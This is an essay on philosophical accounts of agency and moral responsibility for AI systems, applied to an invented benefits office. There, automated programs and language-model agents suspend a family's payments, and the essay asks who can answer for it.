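In the last row of the table, autonomy has Chai and Railton's meaning, which is the ability to exercise the other six capacities independently. The rules program barely has those capacities, so it cannot have much autonomy in this sense, although it is highly autonomous in the everyday sense that nobody supervises it from day to day.

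One system clearly has more agency than another only if its profile is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the caseworker ranks above all three programs. The scoring model and the rules program cannot be ranked against each other, because the model represents much more but only the rules program selects between two outcomes. Anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how much each capacity matters, which depends on the purpose of the ranking.

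All seven capacities concern what goes on inside a system or how freely it operates. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, profiles agents by four properties: autonomy, goal complexity, generality across tasks, and *efficacy*, the ability to affect the environment directly. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) adopts the same four for language-model agents in government. Efficacy matters most to the family. The rules program is near the bottom on almost everything else, but it can stop a household's income without anyone pressing a key, so a component with very little agency can still do a great deal of harm.

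Whether something is an agent may still have a clear answer in some cases, just as noon is clearly day even though day turns into night by degrees. The scoring model may clearly not be an agent, even if the notice-writing agent is a borderline case. People also draw lines across a continuum when they need to, as the law does when it sets an age of adulthood. Some philosophers hold that the kind of agency needed for responsibility is all or nothing.

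### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways an observer can try to predict what a system will do. One is to work from its physics. Another is to assume that it will do what its designers built it to do. The third, which Dennett called the *intentional stance*, is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and work out what something with those beliefs and desires would do.

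The best way to predict what the notice-writing agent does after an email bounces is to take the intentional stance, which means treating the agent as having beliefs and desires. In Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. The stance also works on a thermostat, but it adds nothing to what we already know from the thermostat's design.

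Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour does not depend on their choice. An observer who refuses to take it towards a caseworker will make worse predictions than one who takes it, so agency on this view is not a matter of taste.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, give the observer a larger role. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four and argue that checking each one first requires a choice: where the system's boundary runs, which variables to use in tracing the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They call a set of such choices a *reference frame*.

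The argument is strongest for goals. One could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The problem can be stated precisely in reinforcement learning, where researchers describe a goal with a reward function that gives each outcome a number. If that number is always zero, every way of behaving earns the same total, so whatever a system does is optimal. Every possible behaviour therefore fits at least one goal. Ruling out such trivial goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or, following Dennett, for useful ones.

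*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information, with genuine agency found only in the highest.

The objection is too quick, because a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be a plain fact once the frame is fixed. A seated train passenger moves at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to the carriage. But physicists also have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, leave open which principles should guide it, and describe their argument as philosophical, with a formal proof still to come. Without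 such rules or principles, two people who disagree about the notice-writing agent may each be right in their own frame and have no way to continue the discussion.

### Levels of abstraction

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) had already explained more precisely how a description matters. An *observable* is a feature of a system together with the range of values it can take. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Suppose a collector, a mechanic and an insurer are discussing the same car. The collector mentions its alarm and its single previous owner, the mechanic its replacement engine, and the insurer the price of spare parts. Each describes the car correctly, but at a different level of abstraction.

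At any level, a system that changes has a set of states and a set of rules that take it from one state to another. Floridi and Sanders count it as an agent at that level if it meets three conditions:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without directly responding to something outside it.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

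This kind of autonomy is much weaker than the ability to choose one's own goals. To have it, a system needs only two states and a way to move between them unprompted.

Their main example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie described in 1961 and built from matchboxes. It has one box for each of about 300 positions the board can be in on the machine's turn. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a move. The operator takes a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes the move its colour stands for. If the machine loses, the operator removes the bead drawn for each of its moves. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same colour, and after a win, with four.

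Allowing for symmetry, there are three possible opening moves: a corner, an edge and the centre. If the first box starts with one bead for each, the machine opens in a corner with probability 1/3. If it does so and wins, the box then holds four corner beads, one edge bead and one centre bead, so the probability of a corner opening next time is 2/3. If it loses instead, that probability drops to zero. After enough games the machine no longer loses.

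Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see. Someone who watches a single game sees a machine that responds to its opponent and picks moves unpredictably, so it is interactive and autonomous. But one game is too short to show whether its way of playing changes, so it is not adaptive at that level. Someone who watches a long tournament sees it improve, so at that level it meets all three conditions. Someone who can also look inside the boxes sees that the operator always draws a bead at random and updates the boxes by the same rule, and that only the number of beads varies. At this most detailed level Menace is not adaptive, so it is not an agent.

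Modern software raises the same issue because most users cannot read the code of the programs they use. Floridi and Sanders think a level of abstraction that hides the code is appropriate for these users. The notice-writing software might then be an agent for the caseworker but only a program for the engineer who maintains it.

If the engineer knows better simply because the most detailed description is always the correct one, then a caseworker may not be an agent either. A complete physical description of the caseworker's brain might also show only fixed laws acting on changing states. This is a good reason not to treat the lowest level of description as the only true one, but it is not a reason to prefer the level with the least information.

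### Moral agents without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They ask the reader to imagine watching two carers, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Each responds to the patient, makes flexible decisions about treatment and revises its procedures based on what has worked. H then kills the patient, while W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program. Floridi and Sanders argue that if the camera doesn't reveal which is which, we must accept that both are moral agents.

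This argument depends heavily on the camera. Even if nobody can tell a wax apple from a real one in a photograph, only the real one is edible. Floridi and Sanders would answer that what the camera leaves out, such as intentions and free will, is irrelevant to whether something is the *source* of good or evil. Anyone who thinks a moral agent must have intentions will object that the camera leaves out what matters.

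They also propose a way to judge such an agent. One chooses a tolerance t and a function f that turns the observables at the chosen level into a number. The agent is morally good if f never exceeds t, and evil if any action pushes f above t. For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the rules program, if it were an agent, f could be the share of suspended families who were entitled to their money. With t at 2%, the program would become evil when it wrongly suspended a 21st family out of 1,000 suspended.

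Floridi and Sanders accept that people have to set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The calculation therefore resembles a quality standard, and could equally be applied to the purity of a town's water. A manager made the more obviously moral decision, which was to tolerate 20 wrongly suspended families in every thousand.

Floridi and Sanders do not claim that programs deserve blame, and they agree that it would be ridiculous to scold one. They call something *accountable* for an outcome if it is the moral source of that outcome, and *responsible* only if it also had the right mental states. Their "accountable" is thus weaker than "answerable", because something can be accountable even if nobody can ask it for its reasons. A rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, though for the dog it is a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying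 to avoid doing either, so he was accountable but not responsible.

Separating the two ideas lets people call a program's conduct bad without calling the program guilty. Engineers can repair the program, disconnect it or delete it. Floridi and Sanders compare this to building higher banks along a river that might flood, which no one regards as punishment. The comparison is awkward for them because no one calls the river a moral agent. They can reply that the river fails the three conditions, but engineers would treat a dangerous program in much the same way whether or not it met them.

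Floridi and Sanders see it as a further benefit of their view that we can stop looking for a guilty human being whenever something goes wrong, but this also makes the view risky. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show how human moral agents and computers differ, and asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Finding that the program is a source of harm at the user's level does not answer that question, because the designer may be a source of the same harm at a level that includes the designer's choices, and designers do have the mental states that responsibility requires.

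Floridi still argues that something can be an agent without having a mind. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by him, describes recent AI as having separated successful agency from intelligence. He suggests that we ask what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether they really think.

### Too many agents

Critics often complain that this method counts too many things as agents. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca uses the octopus arm as an example. About three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When the animal fetches an object, the arm's own nerves determine where the arm bends, without the brain. A severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. An octopus arm responds to what it touches, moves without detailed commands and adjusts its movements, so it appears to meet all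 three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Figà-Talamanca nevertheless denies that the arm is an agent, because we can make sense of what it does only by referring to the whole octopus. He argues that the same is true of an AI system, whose behaviour we can make sense of only by referring to the people who use it or the wider system in which it operates.

Being part of something larger cannot be the reason the arm is not an agent, because a caseworker is part of an office and is still an agent. Chai and Railton also note that an organised group can consist of agents and be capable of agency itself. The argument needs the stronger claim that the part's behaviour makes sense *only* by reference to the whole. That seems true of the arm, but it is false of the caseworker, who has personal aims such as paying the rent and may be looking for another job. The notice-writing agent is closer to the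 arm, since only the office's purposes explain why it writes to this family. However, the same model could be used by a different office, which is not true of an arm.

A system can also count as an agent at one level of abstraction only because the observer does not know what causes its changes. Suppose the contractor retrains the scoring model every month on the caseworkers' latest verdicts, but the manager sees only claims going in and scores coming out. At the manager's level, the model meets all three conditions: it is interactive, it changes between claims without any visible cause, and its way of scoring shifts with experience. If the contractor then shows the manager the retraining schedule and the data, the manager can see that the changes have outside causes, and the model no longer counts as an agent. The model itself is the same, but the description now includes the contractor's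 staff.

Floridi and Sanders reply that a level must suit the purpose of the analysis. Some models of a system are more informative, coherent or explanatory than others, so stating the level does not make every model equally good. They also think that most things, such as the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall, are not agents at any level. A companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), defends levels as a way to gain knowledge of a system.

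This answer works well when people agree on the purpose. If an engineer wants to know why the letter left out the two addresses, the level should include the agent's instructions. If the family wants to know who can restore the payment, the level should include the manager and the contractor, even if leaving them out seems natural to the manager. So, at least in inquiries into responsibility, the requirement rules out treating something as an agent only because of the manager's ignorance. The requirement helps less when purposes conflict. For example, a company selling the scoring model may prefer a description in which the model learned and decided, with no mention of the company's employees.

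### Agency as something people grant

Such motives are central to Timaite and Castelle's account in *Agents without Agency* (2025). Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to machines, in the course of social life, rather than a property of an individual system. The linguistic anthropologist Laura Ahearn wrote in 2001 that it is not useful to speak of having more or less agency, because agency is not a quantity that anyone can measure. If she is right, neither Rammert's levels nor Chai and Railton's scales measure agency.

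Part of the evidence comes from language. In Samoan, a speaker can mark the boy in "the boy threw the rock" differently from the boy in "the boy fell", and anthropologists have used such markings to find out whom a community regards as an agent. English speakers can more easily leave the agent out, as in "Your payment has been suspended".

Timaite and Castelle also examined six influential definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. They used a scheme by the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame one's behaviour, and that one has a right, and perhaps a duty, to behave that way. All six definitions included control and composition. Only Cristiano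 Castelfranchi's addressed an agent's relations with others, by including anticipation and one element of accountability, obligation.

They then ask whether people treat today's software agents as accountable in practice, for example whether a user would blame an agent for a failure or expect it to answer for what it did, and whether anyone would give it a present and expect one in return. They think these questions sound absurd at the moment, so although agents are much discussed, there is little agency in the social sense. They say this could change if law or custom licensed software to act in a limited field, as California has licensed self-driving cars and, in at least one case, withdrawn the permission.

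Their political argument is that companies gain from talk of "increasing agency", because the maker of a product with its own agency can blame the product for a failure. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability because the law treats its AI agent as a person, though they think the law is unlikely to do so soon. In the benefits office, a spokesperson might say that "an AI agent cut off some families by mistake". That would be false, since the rules program stopped the payments and the notice-writing agent only wrote to people about it, and it would leave out the manager who chose 0.8. Timaite and Castelle show that companies have a reason to talk like this, but experiments would be needed to find out whether it changes whom people blame.

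The argument about motives also holds under any account of agency. A company could distract people from its own conduct by saying something true about its software, just as an employer could by pointing to a junior employee's real mistake.

Some things exist only because people grant them. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and a licensed driver is someone whom an authority has licensed. Being a person whom others may ask for reasons looks like a status of this kind. The social account explains this part of agency, and not only how people talk about it, because it specifies what the status consists of, who can confer it and why these may differ from one society to another.

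The view that agency is only a status others grant is much less convincing as an account of the capacity to act. Slave-owning societies often denied enslaved people legal standing and treated them as property. If the view were correct, those societies would have been right that enslaved people had no agency. But enslaved people planned, refused and escaped, and those who denied their agency were wrong. People also make the opposite mistake, for example when they think an angry spirit sent a storm. These can be mistakes only if agency depends on something besides what people attribute.

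Timaite and Castelle rely on such facts themselves. They compare researchers who look for deception in language models to diviners who uncover hidden intentions they assumed from the start, since some experiments begin by telling the model what it "wants" to achieve. They also report Kockelman's view that language models have minimal access, if any, to the world outside their text. This claim about the models is true or false regardless of what anyone attributes to them. The flexibility half of Enfield and Kockelman's scheme is also about what something can do.

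The driving licence shows how status and capacity are related. An authority can grant or withdraw a licence in a day, while the ability to drive takes months to acquire and survives the loss of the licence. Examiners grant licences partly on evidence of that ability, so the status is distinct from the capacity but depends partly on it. Chai and Railton's profiles can be evidence of what the notice-writing agent is able to do, but they cannot show that anyone has given it the standing to answer for a letter, and in the benefits office no one has.

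## Where the action lies when people and programs work together

None of the programs in the benefits office could be held responsible for stopping the family's money, and the caseworker barely had time to open the file. It may be a mistake to look for a single person or program that stopped it. When two people carry a piano upstairs that neither could lift alone, the pair carried it up, though neither person did. The office, as a combination of people and programs, may have stopped the payment in a similar way.

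The comparison with two movers carrying a piano upstairs supports the claim about software less than it seems to. Each mover grips, lifts and climbs, and if one lets go, the piano's owner can ask that person why. The example shows that an action can belong to a pair even though each member also acts. The claim about software goes further, because some parts of the combination are not people and may not act at all.

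### Who is flying the Airbus?

Rammert, who ranked machines on five levels of agency, also asks how people and machines act together. He gives the example of an Airbus taking 200 tourists to Tenerife and asks who is really flying it.

A humanist will say that the pilot flies the plane, because he knows where it is going, thinks about when to intervene, and has to answer for the flight as the person in command. But in some accidents the outcome depended on what the pilot said to the co-pilot or to a flight controller. The humanist may then have to say that a crew is flying the plane, or a crew that divides the work with people in several control centres. The company that runs the airline is also a candidate, since it chose the route and the departure time and would not send the plane without enough paying passengers.

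An engineer is more likely to start with the engines, the rudder and the radio. Rammert thinks that calling these parts agents explains nothing new. The autopilot is a better candidate for an agent, since for most of the flight it measures and corrects the plane's height, speed and direction. The automatic landing system sometimes even prevents the pilot from intervening.

Rammert's own answer is that what he calls a *hybrid constellation* of people, machines and programs flies the plane, rather than the people or the machinery alone. To describe the action, one has to say what each part does, how the parts connect, and how much agency each has at the time. He limits this idea to advanced technology that is too closely knit with people's work to separate from it, so it does not cover a carpenter using a hammer.

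Rammert thinks people usually name one actor because it simplifies a complicated story. Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" became known only because he wrote it down, printers set it in type, and hundreds of professors taught it. People leave this out and credit Descartes alone, which is easier to teach and remember.

Naming Descartes shortens the story, but it also identifies the only person who could be expected to defend the sentence against an objection. The printers helped to make it famous, but nobody would expect them to defend it. Similarly, a plane needs much more than a pilot to get to Tenerife, but the pilot is the person to ask about a dangerous landing.

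Rammert also distinguishes ways of organising such a combination. In a *hierarchy*, each part has a fixed task, follows general rules and passes its result to the next. An open system of autonomous units is the other extreme. In what he calls *framed interactivity*, which lies between the two, the parts work side by side and adapt to one another within a common frame. He draws on the psychologist Edwin Hutchins, who watched a navy crew bring a large ship into San Diego harbour with a damaged navigation system. One person looked for landmarks, another measured angles and a third drew lines on a chart, while others passed on and corrected the figures. The crew settled into this division of labour as they worked, without anyone having planned it.

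The benefits office is a hierarchy, and its one advantage is that an investigator can follow the family's claim from the score to the threshold to the suspension. Framed interactivity was rare in technology when Rammert wrote in 2008. Language-model agents that hand work to one another within set permissions fit his description well. An investigator may find that a bad result came from an exchange between them that no one specified in advance.

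### Latour's actors

The French sociologist Bruno Latour defined actors more broadly, as anything that makes a difference to what something else does, whether or not it has intentions. The test is to compare what happens with the thing and without it. An object can allow, encourage, or hinder what people do without determining it.

Latour's best-known example is a person with a gun. He argued that each changes when the two come together. An angry man who only wanted to hurt someone may want to kill once he has a gun. This goal belonged to neither the man nor the gun beforehand, so Latour credited the action to a new actor made up of both. He thought that gun control supporters, who say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association, which replies that people kill people, both wrongly started from a fixed nature, either the gun's or the person's. He likewise credited flying to the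 US Air Force rather than to its bombers.

Unlike the piano example, this one shows how a score can change the caseworker's task as well as supply information for it. The caseworker's job is to find out whether families are entitled to their money, but a caseworker who sees a score of 0.86 at the top of a file may instead start looking for a reason to overrule the computer.

Latour's test counts too many things as actors. The Society Pages reports that one commentator, Sayes, calls it a "minimal conception" of agency because it includes every entity that makes a difference to another. The family would have kept their money without the out-of-date address, or if the manager had chosen a threshold of 0.9. Both the address and the manager are therefore actors by Latour's test, but the family can ask only the manager for reasons.

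Latour concluded from the gun example that the various actors must share responsibility. This is true if he meant causal responsibility, but it does not follow if he meant blame, because a thing can contribute to a death without being able to answer for it. *The "Human-Machine" Schism in STS* describes how the two sides of a dispute within science and technology studies would treat a software failure. Latour's followers look to a large network of technicians, salespeople, machine parts, routines and regulators, which suggests that accountability is spread out too. Their opponent Harry Collins insists that people should be more accountable because they are moral agents and machines are not.

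Rammert shares some of these doubts. He complains that Latour "flattened" agency, and separates three levels: causing a change, being able to do otherwise, and acting with intention. His bank clerk and cash machine are alike on the lowest level. These levels are an improvement, but they still rank the parts by what they can do and do not settle who is responsible for the result.

### Nyholm's supervised machines

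In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Nyholm (2017) accepts that machines can act but denies that most of them act alone. He starts with two crashes in 2016. After one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, Google said it clearly bore some responsibility. After a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

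Nyholm sorts agency by what an agent can do. A robot that wanders around a room putting objects of a certain shape into a bucket has the simplest kind, because it pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings. A self-driving car does this too, but it also follows traffic rules and is under the authority of someone who can stop it or take over. It lacks *responsible* agency, which requires the ability to understand criticism and respond by defending or changing one's conduct.

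Whether a supervised agent acts alone depends on who started the activity. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. But if a parent asks the child to rake leaves and checks that the child does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if the child does nearly all the work. Nyholm thinks a self-driving car is like the child raking leaves, because the passenger chooses the destination, and designers and lawmakers decide what counts as safe driving.

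He then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. It was the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult watches and would give orders if necessary. They rob the bank together, yet the adult is the one to blame. So those who act together need not share the blame equally, and a machine can do most of the work without bearing most, or even any, of the responsibility.

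This also helps with Latour's example of the gun. Nyholm can agree that the man and the gun together did what neither would have done alone, and still ask which of them started the act, which could have stopped it, and which understands what was wrong with it.

When several people are involved, Nyholm suggests five questions for finding the most responsible. He wrote them for cars and military robots, but they carry over to the rules program:

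| Question | Answer in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls it? | The caseworker on paper, the manager in practice |
| Who can start it, stop it or take over? | The manager; the caseworker can only reverse one suspension at a time |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The manager's, through the threshold |
| Who is best placed to watch what it does? | The caseworker, for about two minutes a case |
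| Who understands roughly how it works? | The manager for the threshold, the contractor for the score |

The caseworker is less to blame than the office's rules suggest. In the robbery, one adult had the idea, kept watch and was ready to step in. In the office, the manager had the idea, and the caseworker's job is to step in, but only after the program has stopped the money. Nyholm's supervisors also would intervene if they saw the need. The caseworker could have intervened, but hardly anyone would have spotted a mismatched address in the time available.

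De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, objects that the five questions can have different people as their answers. One person may be able to stop a car, another to update it and a third to observe it. The car may also take part in two collaborations at once, one with its owner, who wants groceries, and one with its maker, which decides how it gets to the shop. The owner and maker have separate goals and are not on the same team. De Jong accepts that Nyholm may be right in ideal conditions, but doubts that anyone could divide the responsibility satisfactorily in practice.

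De Jong also cites the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued that human supervision is sometimes impossible because a machine is too fast or because supervising it would cost too much. No one could check a program that makes thousands of decisions a second, but the office could hire enough people to spend ten minutes on each of the day's 200 files. That would take 33 hours and 20 minutes, or slightly more than four people's working day. Lack of time may therefore excuse the caseworker, but it does not excuse whoever decided that one caseworker was enough.

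### Partners or instruments?

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts Nyholm's account of what machines can do but thinks "collaboration" is the wrong word for it. A machine does not act together with a person just because the person supervises it, and current AI lacks the abilities that acting together requires. People who do something together normally know that they are doing so, but the rules program has no information about the caseworker.

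Köhler accepts that such systems are agents. By a test much like List's, he counts even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as an agent. But an agent can also be an instrument, as animals often are. For example, if a man sets his dog on a neighbour, we can explain why he is to blame for the bite without a theory of joint action, even though the dog did the biting and he could not have predicted exactly where it would bite.

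Rammert would object that an instrument does the same thing whenever someone uses it, while advanced programs choose between options and ask their users questions. The example of the dog answers this objection well, because a dog can be an instrument and still choose. Köhler's view also makes it clearer how to judge the caseworker. The manager used the rules program to stop suspicious payments, and the caseworker merely worked at a later stage of the process. The view is less helpful for judging the contractor, who built the instrument for someone else to use.

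Nyholm's approach is more useful for thinking about people who build things. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, apply it to AI agents that do complicated tasks with little supervision. They return to the bank robbery to separate four degrees of involvement. A driver who has a seizure and crashes into the bank, letting someone rob it, has only helped to cause the robbery. A child who joins in thinking it is a game acts on purpose without understanding why. Another child may know that the aim is to get money but not grasp what is wrong with stealing. An adult robber understands both. Clatterbuck and colleagues thought it unclear whether the AI agents expected at the time would do more than cause things, so the full responsibility has to fall on people.

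These people include developers, because they make choices that users never see. Suppose two people want dinner at a popular restaurant that takes no bookings. Both think they have a 50% chance of a table, and both would enjoy eating there more than twice as much as eating at a dull restaurant where a table is certain. One tries the popular restaurant and the other goes to the dull one. An AI agent that arranges dinners has to choose between them too. Its developer could make it copy each user's attitude to risk, offer a menu of attitudes, or fix the same one for everyone. A developer who fixes more of the agent's behavior has a larger part in what it does.

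The threshold of 0.8 also reflects an attitude to risk, since a lower one would catch more fraud but cut off more honest families. In the invented office, the manager chose the threshold. If the contractor had built it in and hidden it, the manager would have decided only whether to buy the program.

Treating developers as supervisors raises a difficulty. A contractor who studies the model's mistakes every month and corrects them is plainly supervising it, while one who delivered it two years ago and has not looked since is not. If only actual supervision counted, the careless contractor would be less responsible. Nyholm can avoid this result because he allows responsibility to come from people's roles and rights as well as from direct control. But then responsibility often depends on who *should* have been supervising, and knowing that people and machines were collaborating does not settle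 that.

### Chains with no one watching

Programs were already doing this sort of work together when Rammert wrote. He describes a London enforcement system that combined surveillance cameras, pattern-recognition software and databases with programs that sent out demands for payment. It did work that would otherwise have needed many police officers and clerks.

Suppose the benefits office also replaces the caseworker with a second language-model agent. The family emails to complain. The notice-writing agent passes the complaint to the reviewing agent, which reruns the scoring model on the claim. The score is still 0.86 because the two addresses still differ, so the reviewing agent confirms the suspension. The notice-writing agent then writes a courteous reply, without anyone at the office having read the complaint, the new score or the reply.

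The reviewing agent is in a sense supervising the rules program, since it can reverse what the program does. But on Nyholm's account, a machine cannot be the responsible authority in a collaboration, for the same reason that the child in the bank cannot. So we have to follow the chain back to a person, in this case the manager who set it up and could switch it off.

Nyholm concedes that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of machines and could not stop them. Here the manager still has control and could stop the whole chain in a minute, but does not know there is any reason to. Nyholm's argument about a simpler case also covers this one. If I use a dangerous device that works at random, I cannot excuse myself by saying I could not predict what it would do, because I knew that when I switched it on. The manager likewise knew that no person would read the complaints.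 The manager could not have foreseen what would happen to this particular family, but we blame a driver who shuts his eyes even though he cannot foresee which pedestrian he will hit.

This works less well once the chain involves other companies. The reviewing agent might check addresses with another company's agent, which might buy its data from a third company. Each company set up its own link and can stop it, but none of them set up the whole chain, and perhaps none knows that it ends in a family losing its income. This is de Jong's problem of separate collaborations, but with more collaborations and nobody in a position to see the whole. Nyholm says that cases in which the people involved share no obvious collaboration raise very difficult questions, which he does not try to settle.

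### Does the word "agent" let people off?

In *Moral agency without responsibility?* (2020), Alexis Fritz, Wiebke Brandt, Henner Gimpel and Sarah Bayer argue that only human beings should count as agents or moral agents, so it is already a mistake to call the components agents. The people they criticize include Floridi, Deborah Johnson and the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who treats moral agency as spread over people and things. They criticize Johnson even though she denies that computer systems are moral agents in their own right.

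Fritz and colleagues argue that a person and a program bring things about in different ways, not that software is morally unimportant. The manager chose 0.8 for a reason and could have chosen otherwise, while the program compared two numbers. If we call both of them agents, we use one word for two kinds of causation. Several actors of the same sort then seem to have contributed to the suspension, with the manager as just one of them. Fritz and colleagues therefore want any description to distinguish the people, the programs and the relations between them, so that human responsibility remains clear.

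A defender of distributed agency can answer that the word "agency" need not blur any distinctions. Rammert applies it to both people and machines and still separates causing a change from acting with intention. That is true of Rammert, but his levels of agency are easy to lose outside a sociology paper. For example, a company that tells a customer "our agent reviewed your case" is unlikely to say which level it means.

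The defender can also deny that adding a program to the list reduces the manager's blame, since blame is not a fixed total to be divided. Two people who plan and carry out a robbery together may each deserve as much blame as either would have deserved alone. Verbeek, quoted by De Jong, goes further and says that seeing the moral significance of technologies "makes us more responsible, rather than less". If putting the score at the top of the file changes how caseworkers read it, then whoever designed the screen bears some responsibility that nobody would have noticed by looking only at people's decisions.

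*Becoming responsible* argues that the older idea of responsibility suited actions with direct, stable and clearly attributable consequences, and that interconnected technology is making it inadequate. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, describe automated healthcare as "co-agency" among staff, patients, instruments and learning systems. In their view, a robot can act only because people deploy and maintain it, and people cannot do that work independently of the robot and its infrastructure.

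People and programs may well depend on each other, but only the people can answer for what they do. A nurse relies on a monitor, and the monitor depends on her to change its battery, but only she can explain why she trusted it. Kropp and Renner go on to ask what principles should guide responsibility in such systems, which they would not need to do if describing shared agency had already answered the question. Fritz and colleagues are therefore right that a list of everything that made a difference is no guide to blame. They have a weaker case for banning the word "agent", since Nyholm and Köhler both apply it to machines and still leave the responsibility with people.

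## Whether the whole system can be an actor

When the family says "the office cut us off", they may be naming an actor in its own right, as well as a collection of people and programs that handled the same claim. Two people who carry a piano upstairs are a group only until they put it down, but the benefits office's manager, caseworkers and contractor could all leave within a year, and the office would go on paying allowances and suspending claims under the same rules.

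### Why a firm qualifies and a crowd does not

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known defence of this idea in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They define a group agent as an organised collective that has its own representations and goals and acts on them. This definition applies List's three conditions for any agent to a group. A crowd crossing a square has no goals of its own, although each person in it does. A firm can meet all three conditions because its accounts and reports describe its situation, its directors set targets, and its staff work towards those targets.

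Cooperation alone does not make a group an actor. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of workers on strike, who act together and may share an intention, although each worker is still the agent. A firm also has a structure for making decisions, which the philosopher Peter French described in 1979 as an organisational chart plus rules for what counts as a corporate decision. Under such rules, three directors raising their hands at a board meeting may count as the company's decision to buy a factory, while the same gesture at a party would not.

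List's argument that such agents are real, and not just a manner of speaking, has two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of what certain organised collectives do without treating them as agents with intentions.
2. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without crediting it with some property, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property.

Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because the fields help explain what they observe. Economists similarly routinely explain firms' behaviour by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit this description better than any human being does.

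The benefits office illustrates the first premise. Suppose a court rules that the office may not suspend anyone over mismatched addresses. We can predict that these suspensions will stop without knowing whether the manager will change the rules program, the contractor will retrain the model or the caseworkers will check addresses by hand. Whichever happens, a full account of what each person did would leave out the fact that somebody else would probably have brought about the same result if the manager had been on holiday. This is a reason to doubt a sceptic's claim that such an account would explain the result just as well.

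The philosopher Manuel Velasquez rejected French's view. He held that actions always originate in a corporation's members, whose intentions the corporation shapes and carries out (Fourie 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). In his view, a person's beliefs and purposes are real because they exist in a conscious mind, while a group has them only "as if", either by analogy or because the law treats it that way. If Velasquez is right, the office did not literally cut anyone off, and a system made of software could not do so either unless it were conscious. List's conditions do not mention consciousness, so List and Velasquez disagree about what agency requires, not about how firms work.

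### Three programs and a vote

If a group's judgment on every question were the judgment of most of its members, there would be less reason to think of it as a separate agent. A puzzle about courts shows that this cannot always be the case. In the version in Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges have to decide whether to grant a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority therefore favours a retrial, but a majority also rejects each ground, so a court that votes on each ground separately will refuse the retrial.

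The same thing can happen in software. Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring model with three checking programs. Fraud requires both that the family left income undeclared and that they did so deliberately. A payment is missing from this year's form. Program A reports that the family hid it, and Program B reports that they forgot to list it. Program C finds the payment on an earlier form, so it counts the income as declared. It also reports that the family deliberately left the payment off this year's form to avoid listing it twice.

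| | Income undeclared? | Omission deliberate? | Fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program B | Yes | No | No |
| Program C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three programs vote on each premise and the system draws its conclusion from those votes, it will report fraud even though two of the programs report none. If the programs also vote on the conclusion, the system will report that the income was undeclared and the omission was deliberate, but that there was no fraud, which is a contradiction.

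Suppose fraud also requires the sum to be above some minimum, and each program rejects a different one of the three requirements. Each requirement still gets two of the three votes, so the system reports fraud even though all three programs report none.

Changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it meets three conditions: it accepts any consistent set of answers from the members, it gives every member equal weight, and it settles each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to relax one of these conditions or leave some questions unanswered. If it votes only on the premises, it derives its verdict on fraud from those votes and does not count the members' own views on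 fraud.

Is the report of fraud a judgment of the system, or only the output of a voting rule?

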